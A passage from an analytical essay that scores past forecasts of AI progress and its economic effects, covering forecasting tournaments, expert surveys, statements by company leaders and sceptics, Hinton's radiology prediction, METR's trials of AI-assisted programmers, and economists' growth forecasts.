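|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups do look different. People trying to build AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about it, or people who already think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct. It also doesn't show who was right about the timing, because it compares the forecasters only with each other, and we need questions whose answers are now known to judge that.

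### The olympiad gold medal

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or biology, to forecast threats to humanity. The tournament ran for four months and had four stages. According to Hadshar, the organisers designed it to reward both accurate forecasts and arguments that persuaded others.

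By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But superforecasters and experts gave quite different forecasts on AI, and the experts' were more accurate.

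The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. In July 2025 AI systems performed at the level of a gold medal. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question are:

- **Superforecasters:** (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- **Experts:** (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are terrible, since answering 50% would have scored 0.25. They are also fairly close, although the experts thought the result nearly four times as likely. A likelihood ratio shows this difference better. It divides the probability one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability another gave, which here is 0.086 / 0.023, or about 3.7. If we had started with no idea which group understood AI progress better, then after the gold medal we should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1, a probability of about 79%.

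That is useful evidence but far from proof, and a few failures by AI would have done little to offset it. If AI had missed the gold medal, the ratio would have been 0.914 / 0.977, or 0.94, which would barely have favoured the superforecasters. It would take about twenty questions like this one, all about unlikely events that didn't happen, to cancel out one gold medal.

The tournament also asked about three tests for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. AI did better than most participants expected on all three. The table shows the chance each group gave to what happened:

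| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The four results are not independent, because the same fast progress in language models raised all of them. Multiplying their ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor, which overstates the evidence. The real strength of the evidence is between 3.7 and 65 to 1, and probably much closer to 3.7.

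The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on climate technology, but there they were further off, which makes their advantage on AI look less impressive. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tons. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tons and the experts' was 600,000. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts were again further off. The experts may have been closer on AI partly because specialists are hopeful about technology in their own field.

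Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Meng and colleagues found the same result for energy costs.

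### A year when the forecasts were about right

A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives a mixed picture of whether people underestimate AI. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter. About three quarters had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this group was especially likely to overestimate progress.

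Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median forecasts with the best scores AI had reached by the end of the year:

| Test | What it measures | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Computer security contests | 62% | 82% |
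| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some forecasters had expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise especially quickly because AI companies work hard to do well on that benchmark. That was a sensible expectation, but the scores were lower than they had forecast.

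The FrontierMath forecast looks more accurate than it was. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that OpenAI announced a score of 24% for its o3 model while the survey was still open. That score was already higher than the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered later knew about o3 and gave much higher figures. So the forecasters predicted progress in the year after o3 well, but they did not anticipate o3 itself.

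The forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a higher rating on hacking, 65% on acting without human control, and 30% on helping to make weapons such as biological ones. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons question, where many people had doubted that AI could give much help to non-experts. OpenAI makes these ratings itself, so the forecasters were predicting a company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

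Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 predicted AI's test results about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone may expect AI to do very well on tests but think that tests leave out most of what makes work hard. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found almost no connection between people's short-run accuracy and their views on the long-run risks. Predicting last year's test results well is therefore not enough reason to trust someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive.

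### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts new questions to a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its purpose as mapping what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI, and why. The panel also includes superforecasters. Because many of the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether they change their minds.

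In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how well AI would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

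The forecast was bad, but the test was also very small. It had 15 hard problems, so 14% meant about two correct answers and 33% meant five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in total. The best single score was therefore below 7%, and solving a few more problems would raise it a lot. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, perhaps because the test's problems change from time to time.

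The panel's forecasts for FrontierMath, made in August 2025, were also too low. Todd, a member, predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. This is a strange mistake for a panel of experts, because the AI Digest's mostly junior volunteers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025 many months before the panel's forecasts.

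The panel did better on a measure by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, then estimates how long a task can be before an AI system's success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 80%. It calls this length the system's time horizon. In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about an hour and a half. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

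On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that this was already within the range of the forecasts, with more than seven months left in the year. The forecasts will probably turn out too low, but they were not absurd. On this question, the superforecasters gave slightly higher forecasts than the experts.

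The same survey asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a system on sale to the public that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of their occupation on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this would happen, the median expert's forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

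Newspapers are likely to shorten a forecast of when AGI will come, if it comes at all, to "experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the "if". Someone who gives an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

In an earlier question, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel rather than a probability.

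Critics objected that panelists had not been asked how likely rapid progress was. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to wrongly call it rapid, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute accepted the point and changed its wording. An update to *Introducing LEAP* now says the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best.

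Critics also thought the slow scenario was rather fast. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected much less had no slower scenario to choose. One of the researchers replied that people only had to choose the best match, so the slow scenario also covered slower progress. That is fair, but it means we can't tell from the answers how many experts expected AI to stall.

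### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was one of a series of four listed in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The surveys, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, covered people who publish at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. AI Impacts carried out the latest one in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old.

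AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and used the answers of 1,580 researchers. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a response rate of 10% and says researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. The survey is therefore a better guide to the views of academic researchers than to those of insiders.

In the 2024 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The 2024 date for the automation of every occupation was 2098, so the puzzling gap between tasks and occupations remained.

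If the researchers had been using all the available evidence well, new evidence should have been as likely to move their date later as earlier. The date has moved earlier all three times, though the first move was tiny. This suggests that the earlier forecasts put the date too late. But researchers may also have overreacted to a few exciting years, so the newer forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

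We can score some of the smaller forecasts. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing school essays. A few months after ChatGPT appeared, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts and judged that, overall, the researchers had got the speed of progress "just right". They had expected too much from AI in games and robotics and too little in language, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Forecasts that were right only on average would not have helped a translator decide whether to retrain.

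Their forecast for mathematics looks much worse. Todd reports that in the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. By October the company claimed to have solved hundreds of other open problems. Mathematicians have not finished checking the work.

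A median of 2054 means that a researcher thought a solution before that year as likely as one after it, so even if the proof is correct, it would be misleading to say that the researchers were simply wrong by 28 years. The range around a median can be wide. In 2016, for example, the median researcher gave a 10% chance of machines taking over all human labour within 50 years, a 50% chance within 100 years, and a 90% chance within 200. To score the mathematics forecast properly, we would need to know what chance each researcher gave to a solution by 2026. Someone who gave it 5% will get a Brier score of about 0.90 if the proof holds up and 0.0025 if no solution arrives by the end of the year.

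### Company leaders and sceptics

Company leaders and well-known sceptics rarely answer surveys like these, so we have to score what they say in interviews and posts. There they choose what to predict, and they often leave out the probability, the date or both.

In March 2025 Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which meant by September at the latest. In October he said this was already true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. By that standard he was right, and nearly on time. But he had not limited the forecast to Anthropic and its customers when he made it, and most people would have taken him to mean code in general. Most software companies were nowhere near 90% that September, so the forecast was wrong in its ordinary sense, although he was right about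 the direction and about what was happening at his own company.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check because it describes events month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors imagined AI companies speeding up their own research enormously by automating it. Todd cites an estimate from the group behind the scenario that events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At that speed, an event it places 18 months after publication would happen after 20 to 26 months.

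That is impressive for a scenario that many readers thought ridiculous. But its authors assessed its accuracy themselves, and its most extraordinary events come later, when AI is doing most of the research. A scenario can be right about the years before that point and still be wrong about how fast AI improves afterwards. The scenario also described the single path its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year for something and still think it will probably happen after that.

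Sceptics have made some clear mistakes about capabilities. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no system trained only on text would ever learn what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. He thought even a "GPT-5000" would fail. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots were answering that question correctly. He might reply that newer models had learned from text that included his example, but he had said that text-only systems would never learn this. His broader view, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, can't be scored because it has no date.

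Marcus's record is mixed. If OpenAI's mathematical results hold up, Schmidt was right about AI's progress in mathematics and Marcus, who dismissed the idea, was badly wrong. At the start of 2025, Marcus correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, but nearly everyone in the surveys expected the same, so he deserves little credit for it. His bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, will be a better test than either man's commentary. Marcus bet that AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some of the tasks are very demanding, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer prize.

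Rodney Brooks has made himself more accountable than most commentators. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions on his blog, and he has graded them every New Year since. He usually gives a year before which he thinks something won't happen. For a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, that year is 2048. This forecast would be right whether the robot arrived in 2049 or 2149, so we can conclude little more from his successes so far than that he was right not to expect it soon.

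He also predicted that between 2023 and 2027 people would agree on the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning, and he later counted the rise of ChatGPT in 2023 as a success. But ChatGPT is itself a product of deep learning, the training of large neural networks, so a stricter judge might not have counted the prediction as correct. Brooks and Amodei both interpreted their forecasts more generously once they knew the results, which is a good reason to have someone else score them.

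### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared all these groups' forecasts over about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

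This is surprising, because company leaders have an obvious reason to exaggerate. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030*, an article Todd published in 2025, complained that it began with the opinions of chief executives whose "job [is] to overhype". If Todd is right, they did exaggerate, but more cautious people underestimated AI progress by a larger margin.

Todd counts revenue as well as test scores. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but they were earning $30.4 billion. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. These figures show that people were paying for AI much sooner than most forecasters expected, though revenue doesn't directly measure what AI can do, since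 a company can sell more of the same product.

Todd is also grading his own forecasts. He counts three of his five formal ones as inside the ranges he gave and two as much too slow, though some were about the end of 2026 and not yet settled when he wrote. He had already argued in public that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has an interest in finding that the bold forecasters did best. He is open about his mistakes, including his 7% for the mathematics problem. But his headline that "almost everyone" underestimated progress doesn't fit the AI Digest survey very well, since its median forecasts for 2025 were close on several tests and too high on one.

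His explanation of his own errors is more useful than the ranking. In early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether it would stay fast. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misjudged how scores rise. A score that goes from 2% to 10% has multiplied by five, and another fivefold rise would take it to 50%. Someone who expects it to gain another eight points would guess only 18%. Scores can't keep multiplying for long, since none can pass 100%, but this pattern makes it very easy to underestimate how fast low scores on new tests will rise.

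### Will forecasters keep underestimating AI?

We might correct for these mistakes by moving every expert forecast about AI a few years earlier. Some evidence supports this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the institute's panel asked their questions three years apart, and both groups of forecasters expected too little progress on tests. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus also underestimated test scores, even though they were competing for prize money.

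But forecasters in that tournament overestimated other things, such as the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, so the correction may be right for test scores but wrong for other measures of AI. AI companies can see which tests people care about and train their systems to do well on them, which could make scores rise faster than general ability.

Many of the recent mistakes also have the same cause, which is that people expected the older, slower trend to continue when progress sped up in 2024. Forecasters have since noticed the change. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. If most forecasters now follow the faster trend, they will be too optimistic when it slows down. The founders of AI made that mistake after early successes persuaded them that the rest would be easy.

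It may be wiser to widen the range of dates we take seriously than to move the whole range forward. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give a range they were 90% sure would contain each answer. On one question, about how well AI would do in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so different that at most half of them could be right. Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who thought AI was a fad.

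In April 2026 the panel's median expert thought METR's 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect it to reach eight hours until about 2030. Growing from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so progress would have to slow to one doubling every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown.

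These are medians from two separate questions, so few individual experts may hold exactly this view. Some may have chosen a late date because longer tasks are harder to test or because they expect spending on computers to level off. But together the two answers imply that the fast trend will end soon. If the horizon passes eight hours in 2027, experts will have underestimated AI again, despite being told for several years that their forecasts were too slow.

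## Who has been right about what AI does to work and the economy?

Forecasters who expected fast progress in AI have mostly predicted its test scores more accurately than those who did not, but they may not be better at predicting its effects on jobs and growth. Only a few forecasts of those effects are old enough to check, and one of the worst came from a man who understood AI as well as anyone.

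### Invention, product and adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a new technology changes the economy only after researchers invent a method, companies turn it into a product, and people and organisations change how they work to use it. These steps move at different speeds. A new method can spread among researchers in weeks, but a hospital that buys a product based on it has to train staff, rewrite procedures and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the motors, which took decades.

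Self-driving cars show how long it can take to turn a working machine into a product. Five robot vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005, but the public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in part of Phoenix, Arizona.

People who build AI know the technology well but understand much less about the work it might change. Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, suggest several reasons why this misleads them. Builders tend to believe that any learning problem can be solved with enough examples, so they have little reason to study how jobs differ. They often treat doctors and social workers as people who label data, and don't ask them what their work involves. Most early uses of machine learning were also in advertising and shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm. Builders got used to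 calling a problem solved once a system did well on a test, which is a bad habit in medicine or driving. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a technologist who announces the end of a profession to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers.

An experiment at Harvard Business School gives this some support. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, researchers there had 78 workers use AI for tasks outside their own field. AI helped everyone equally with ideas, but workers whose skills were far from the field did 13% worse than the specialists at carrying them out. So knowledge of the job still mattered. An optimist could reply that 13% is a small gap between a specialist and someone who has never done the work.

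Narayanan and Kapoor predicted AI's effects on professions better than they predicted its capabilities. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, they wrote that deep learning worked well "in a limited set of domains and tasks", and they mocked the belief that bigger networks and more hardware would be enough to go much further. As a forecast of capabilities, their essay held up badly over the next four years. But their argument about effects doesn't depend on that forecast, because even a very capable machine can take a long time to change how a hospital works.

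### Could AI remove the delays?

The usual reply, which Crawford's readers made about steam, is that a capable enough AI could do the adapting itself. It could write the software that connects it to a firm's records, redesign the firm's procedures, or run a new firm that takes the old one's customers.

Economists have a way to show why this would matter so much. They often describe an economy's output, *Y*, with a formula like this:

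*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

Here *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *L* is the amount of labour, and *A* measures how well the economy uses both. If firms double their machines but keep the same workers, output rises by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Each further machine adds less, so growth from building machines alone fades. If AI could do everything workers do, firms could build more *L* as well as more *K*. Doubling both would double output, which would pay for still more machines. If AI could also do research, *A* would rise faster too.

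*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek of models in which this loop makes growth accelerate. It also cites Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation, physical limits, or trouble getting AI to do what people want could prevent it.

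How much AI could shorten the usual delays depends on what causes them. Some come from work that AI could do faster, such as rewriting old software. Others come from waiting or needing permission. Researchers testing a cancer drug have to wait to see whether patients live longer, and a law that requires a doctor's signature applies however good the machine is. Nobody has yet measured how much of the delay comes from each kind of cause, and AI-run firms are still too rare for us to learn the answer from them.

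### Hinton and the radiologists

In November 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that radiologists were like the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. So he advised people to stop training radiologists.

He was partly right about the machines. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University reported a system that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average radiologist in their test. Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) tested AI in a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan, but in the trial's AI group, a system sorted the scans by risk and sent most of them to a single radiologist. The AI method found at least as many cancers, with 44% fewer readings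 by radiologists. But such products usually look for a few conditions on one kind of scan, while a radiologist is expected to notice anything wrong. Systems also tend to do worse in hospitals whose patients and scanners differ from those in their training data.

He was wrong about the radiologists. Deena Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay was about $520,000, up 48% in ten years, and many posts were vacant. Hospitals still had work for radiologists, and the growth in staff at the Mayo Clinic was not peculiar to one rich hospital.

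Part of the explanation is that radiologists do much more than read scans. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading them and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had taken over all of the reading, each radiologist could have handled about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). A hospital would then have needed fewer radiologists only if its number of patients had grown by less than 56%. AI actually took over a much smaller share of the reading, and doctors kept ordering more scans.

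Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right about the direction, since hospitals could still end up with fewer radiologists. But his advice was about 2016, and a student who began training that year would have qualified into a shortage. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice, the shortage would have been much worse.

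Hinton's mistake fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account very well, though it is a single famous case. He knew what a network could learn from images but apparently gave little thought to radiologists' other work, or to what hospitals do when scans become easier to read.

### METR's trial with programmers

A better test would be to ask people with different kinds of expertise to forecast the same effect, and then measure it. METR did this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who worked on large, well-known software projects. On average, they had spent five years on their project, which had more than a million lines of code.

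Each programmer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the programmer could use AI for each task. The 246 tasks took about two hours each on average. When AI was allowed, programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude models of early 2025. METR paid them $150 an hour, recorded their screens, and had them report how long each task took.

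Before the results were known, 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning read a detailed description of the trial and forecast what it would find. The researchers paid them more for better forecasts. The table turns the forecasts and the result into minutes, for a task that takes an hour without AI:

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 37 minutes |
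| Programmers' forecast beforehand | 46 minutes |
| Programmers' own estimate afterwards | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 71 minutes |

AI made the programmers 19% slower. The economists had forecast that it would reduce the time they needed by 39%, and the machine-learning experts had forecast 38%, so expertise in machine learning made no visible difference. The programmers, who knew the work, came closer, but they also wrongly expected AI to make them faster.

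More strangely, the programmers still believed after the trial that AI had saved them time. They were reasonably good at judging time in general, and they predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer. But a programmer who finishes a task with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without AI. So even people who use the tool all day don't get the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein's condition requires.

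Recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing instructions, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think the tools helped so little partly because the programmers already knew their projects extremely well and because large old projects have unwritten rules that the AI did not know.

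The experts' forecasts were reasonable given what researchers had published. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, had tested 96 engineers at Google and found that AI cut the time for one realistic task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. An earlier experiment, in which programmers built a very simple web server, had found a saving of 56%. The midpoint of those two figures, 38.5%, is close to the forecast that both groups gave, though this may be a coincidence. Both groups seem to have assumed that results from set tasks would carry over to people's own work.

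The trial is too limited to support some sceptics' conclusion that AI is useless to programmers. It had only 16 participants, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anything from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed up people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might speed up even those in the trial.

### The 2026 follow-up, and code that goes nowhere

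METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but the trial went wrong. METR (2026) reported results for 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. Both margins of error included zero effect.

But METR does not trust these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and METR had also cut its pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they would not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

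Suppose, for example, that a programmer has nine two-hour tasks, which AI shortens by 4%, and one 20-hour task, which AI cuts to two hours. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and about 19 with it, a saving of nearly half. If the programmer keeps the long task out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 4%. Because such tasks can be left out, METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, but it can't say by how much.

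METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much more value they produced with AI. Value is different from time saved. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of data that would have taken many hours to build by hand, but the display may not be worth much. The workers reported producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, according to O'Reilly. After the first trial, it is hard to give such reports much weight.

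Records of what programmers produce don't rely on anyone's impressions. CircleCI, a company whose service tests code automatically, analysed 28 million runs of its system. O'Reilly reports that overall activity rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% less code into the main version of its product. Only 70.8% of attempts to build the software succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. The 59% and 7% figures are not quite comparable, since a few very busy teams could account for most of the overall rise. CircleCI also has a commercial interest in these findings, because it sells tools for this problem. Still, the pattern is what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. AI made writing code much faster, and work piled up at the next step, where someone has to check that the code is right.

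This helps explain how Amodei could be roughly right about the share of code AI would write at his own company while the effect on finished software remained much smaller. Counting lines of code measures how much the AI writes, and only indirectly what customers get.

### What economists and AI specialists expect

Karger and colleagues put the same questions about the American economy to four groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most spent about eight hours on their answers. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. Only 27 of the AI specialists worked at AI companies, and the other 25 studied AI policy.

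Respondents first gave probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that the Forecasting Research Institute also uses with its standing panel. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, can shorten years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in homes and factories anywhere. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate 47% and the rapid 14%.

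The table shows each group's combined probability for moderate or rapid progress, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey. The other columns show median forecasts of yearly growth, first with everything taken into account and then assuming rapid progress:

| Group | Moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–29 | If rapid | Growth 2045–49 | If rapid |
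|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The groups hardly differ on how fast AI will improve or on growth this decade, but they disagree about growth in the late 2040s if AI progresses rapidly. Even in that case, the median AI specialist expects about half the growth Amodei has suggested, although a quarter of the specialists forecast 10% or more.

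It seems odd to imagine machines that can outdo people at most jobs and then forecast growth of 3.3%. The dates partly explain this, because the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but the first growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, so most of that growth would come before such machines existed. The forecasts for the late 2040s are a fairer test, and the economists still predicted 3.5%.

In their written reasons, economists mentioned the long delays with electricity and personal computers, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some pointed out that no rich country has ever kept up growth above 10%. These economists had considered AI that can do research and manage businesses, and most still didn't think it would remove the delays. They may be right, but the survey showed them charts of past growth next to each question, which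 Karger and colleagues acknowledge may have pulled the answers towards the historical rate.

### Do they disagree about AI or about its effects?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic impact mostly disagree about how good AI will get. If so, we could settle much of the argument by watching the machines improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the economists' forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. Their method starts from a standard rule:

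total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into one person's uncertainty and disagreement between people. For growth up to 2030, the economists' results were:

| Where the spread comes from | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
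| Each economist's uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between scenarios | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts reflects uncertainty rather than disagreement. They disagreed roughly fifty times as much about AI's effects as about its progress.

The ratio is so lopsided because economists think faster AI progress would add little to growth. They disagree widely about how likely rapid progress is. A quarter of them gave it a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. But the median economist expects growth of 2.6% after moderate progress and 3.3% after rapid progress. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 6.7% to 20%, at the expense of moderate progress, therefore adds only 0.133 × 0.7, or about 0.09 percentage points, to expected growth. By contrast, the middle half of economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ranges from 2.9%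 to 4.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute got similar results in February 2026, when it put some of the same questions to its standing panel. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the first survey, but expected economic growth of only 3.0% if it happened. The two surveys sampled different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind about AI. It does suggest that economists can consider rapid AI progress much more likely without raising their forecasts of economic growth.

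Cunningham could fairly object that "rapid progress" is broad enough for one person to picture AI that only just meets the description and another to picture something far beyond it. Some of the apparent disagreement about effects would then be disagreement about AI itself. Karger and colleagues accept this but think it is a small part, because the written reasons showed people picturing fairly similar machines. However, few of their respondents had views as extreme as those of the boldest insiders, so differing views of AI may explain much more of the disagreement between Amodei and a typical economist than of the disagreement among economists.

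### Acemoglu's estimate and the insiders' claims

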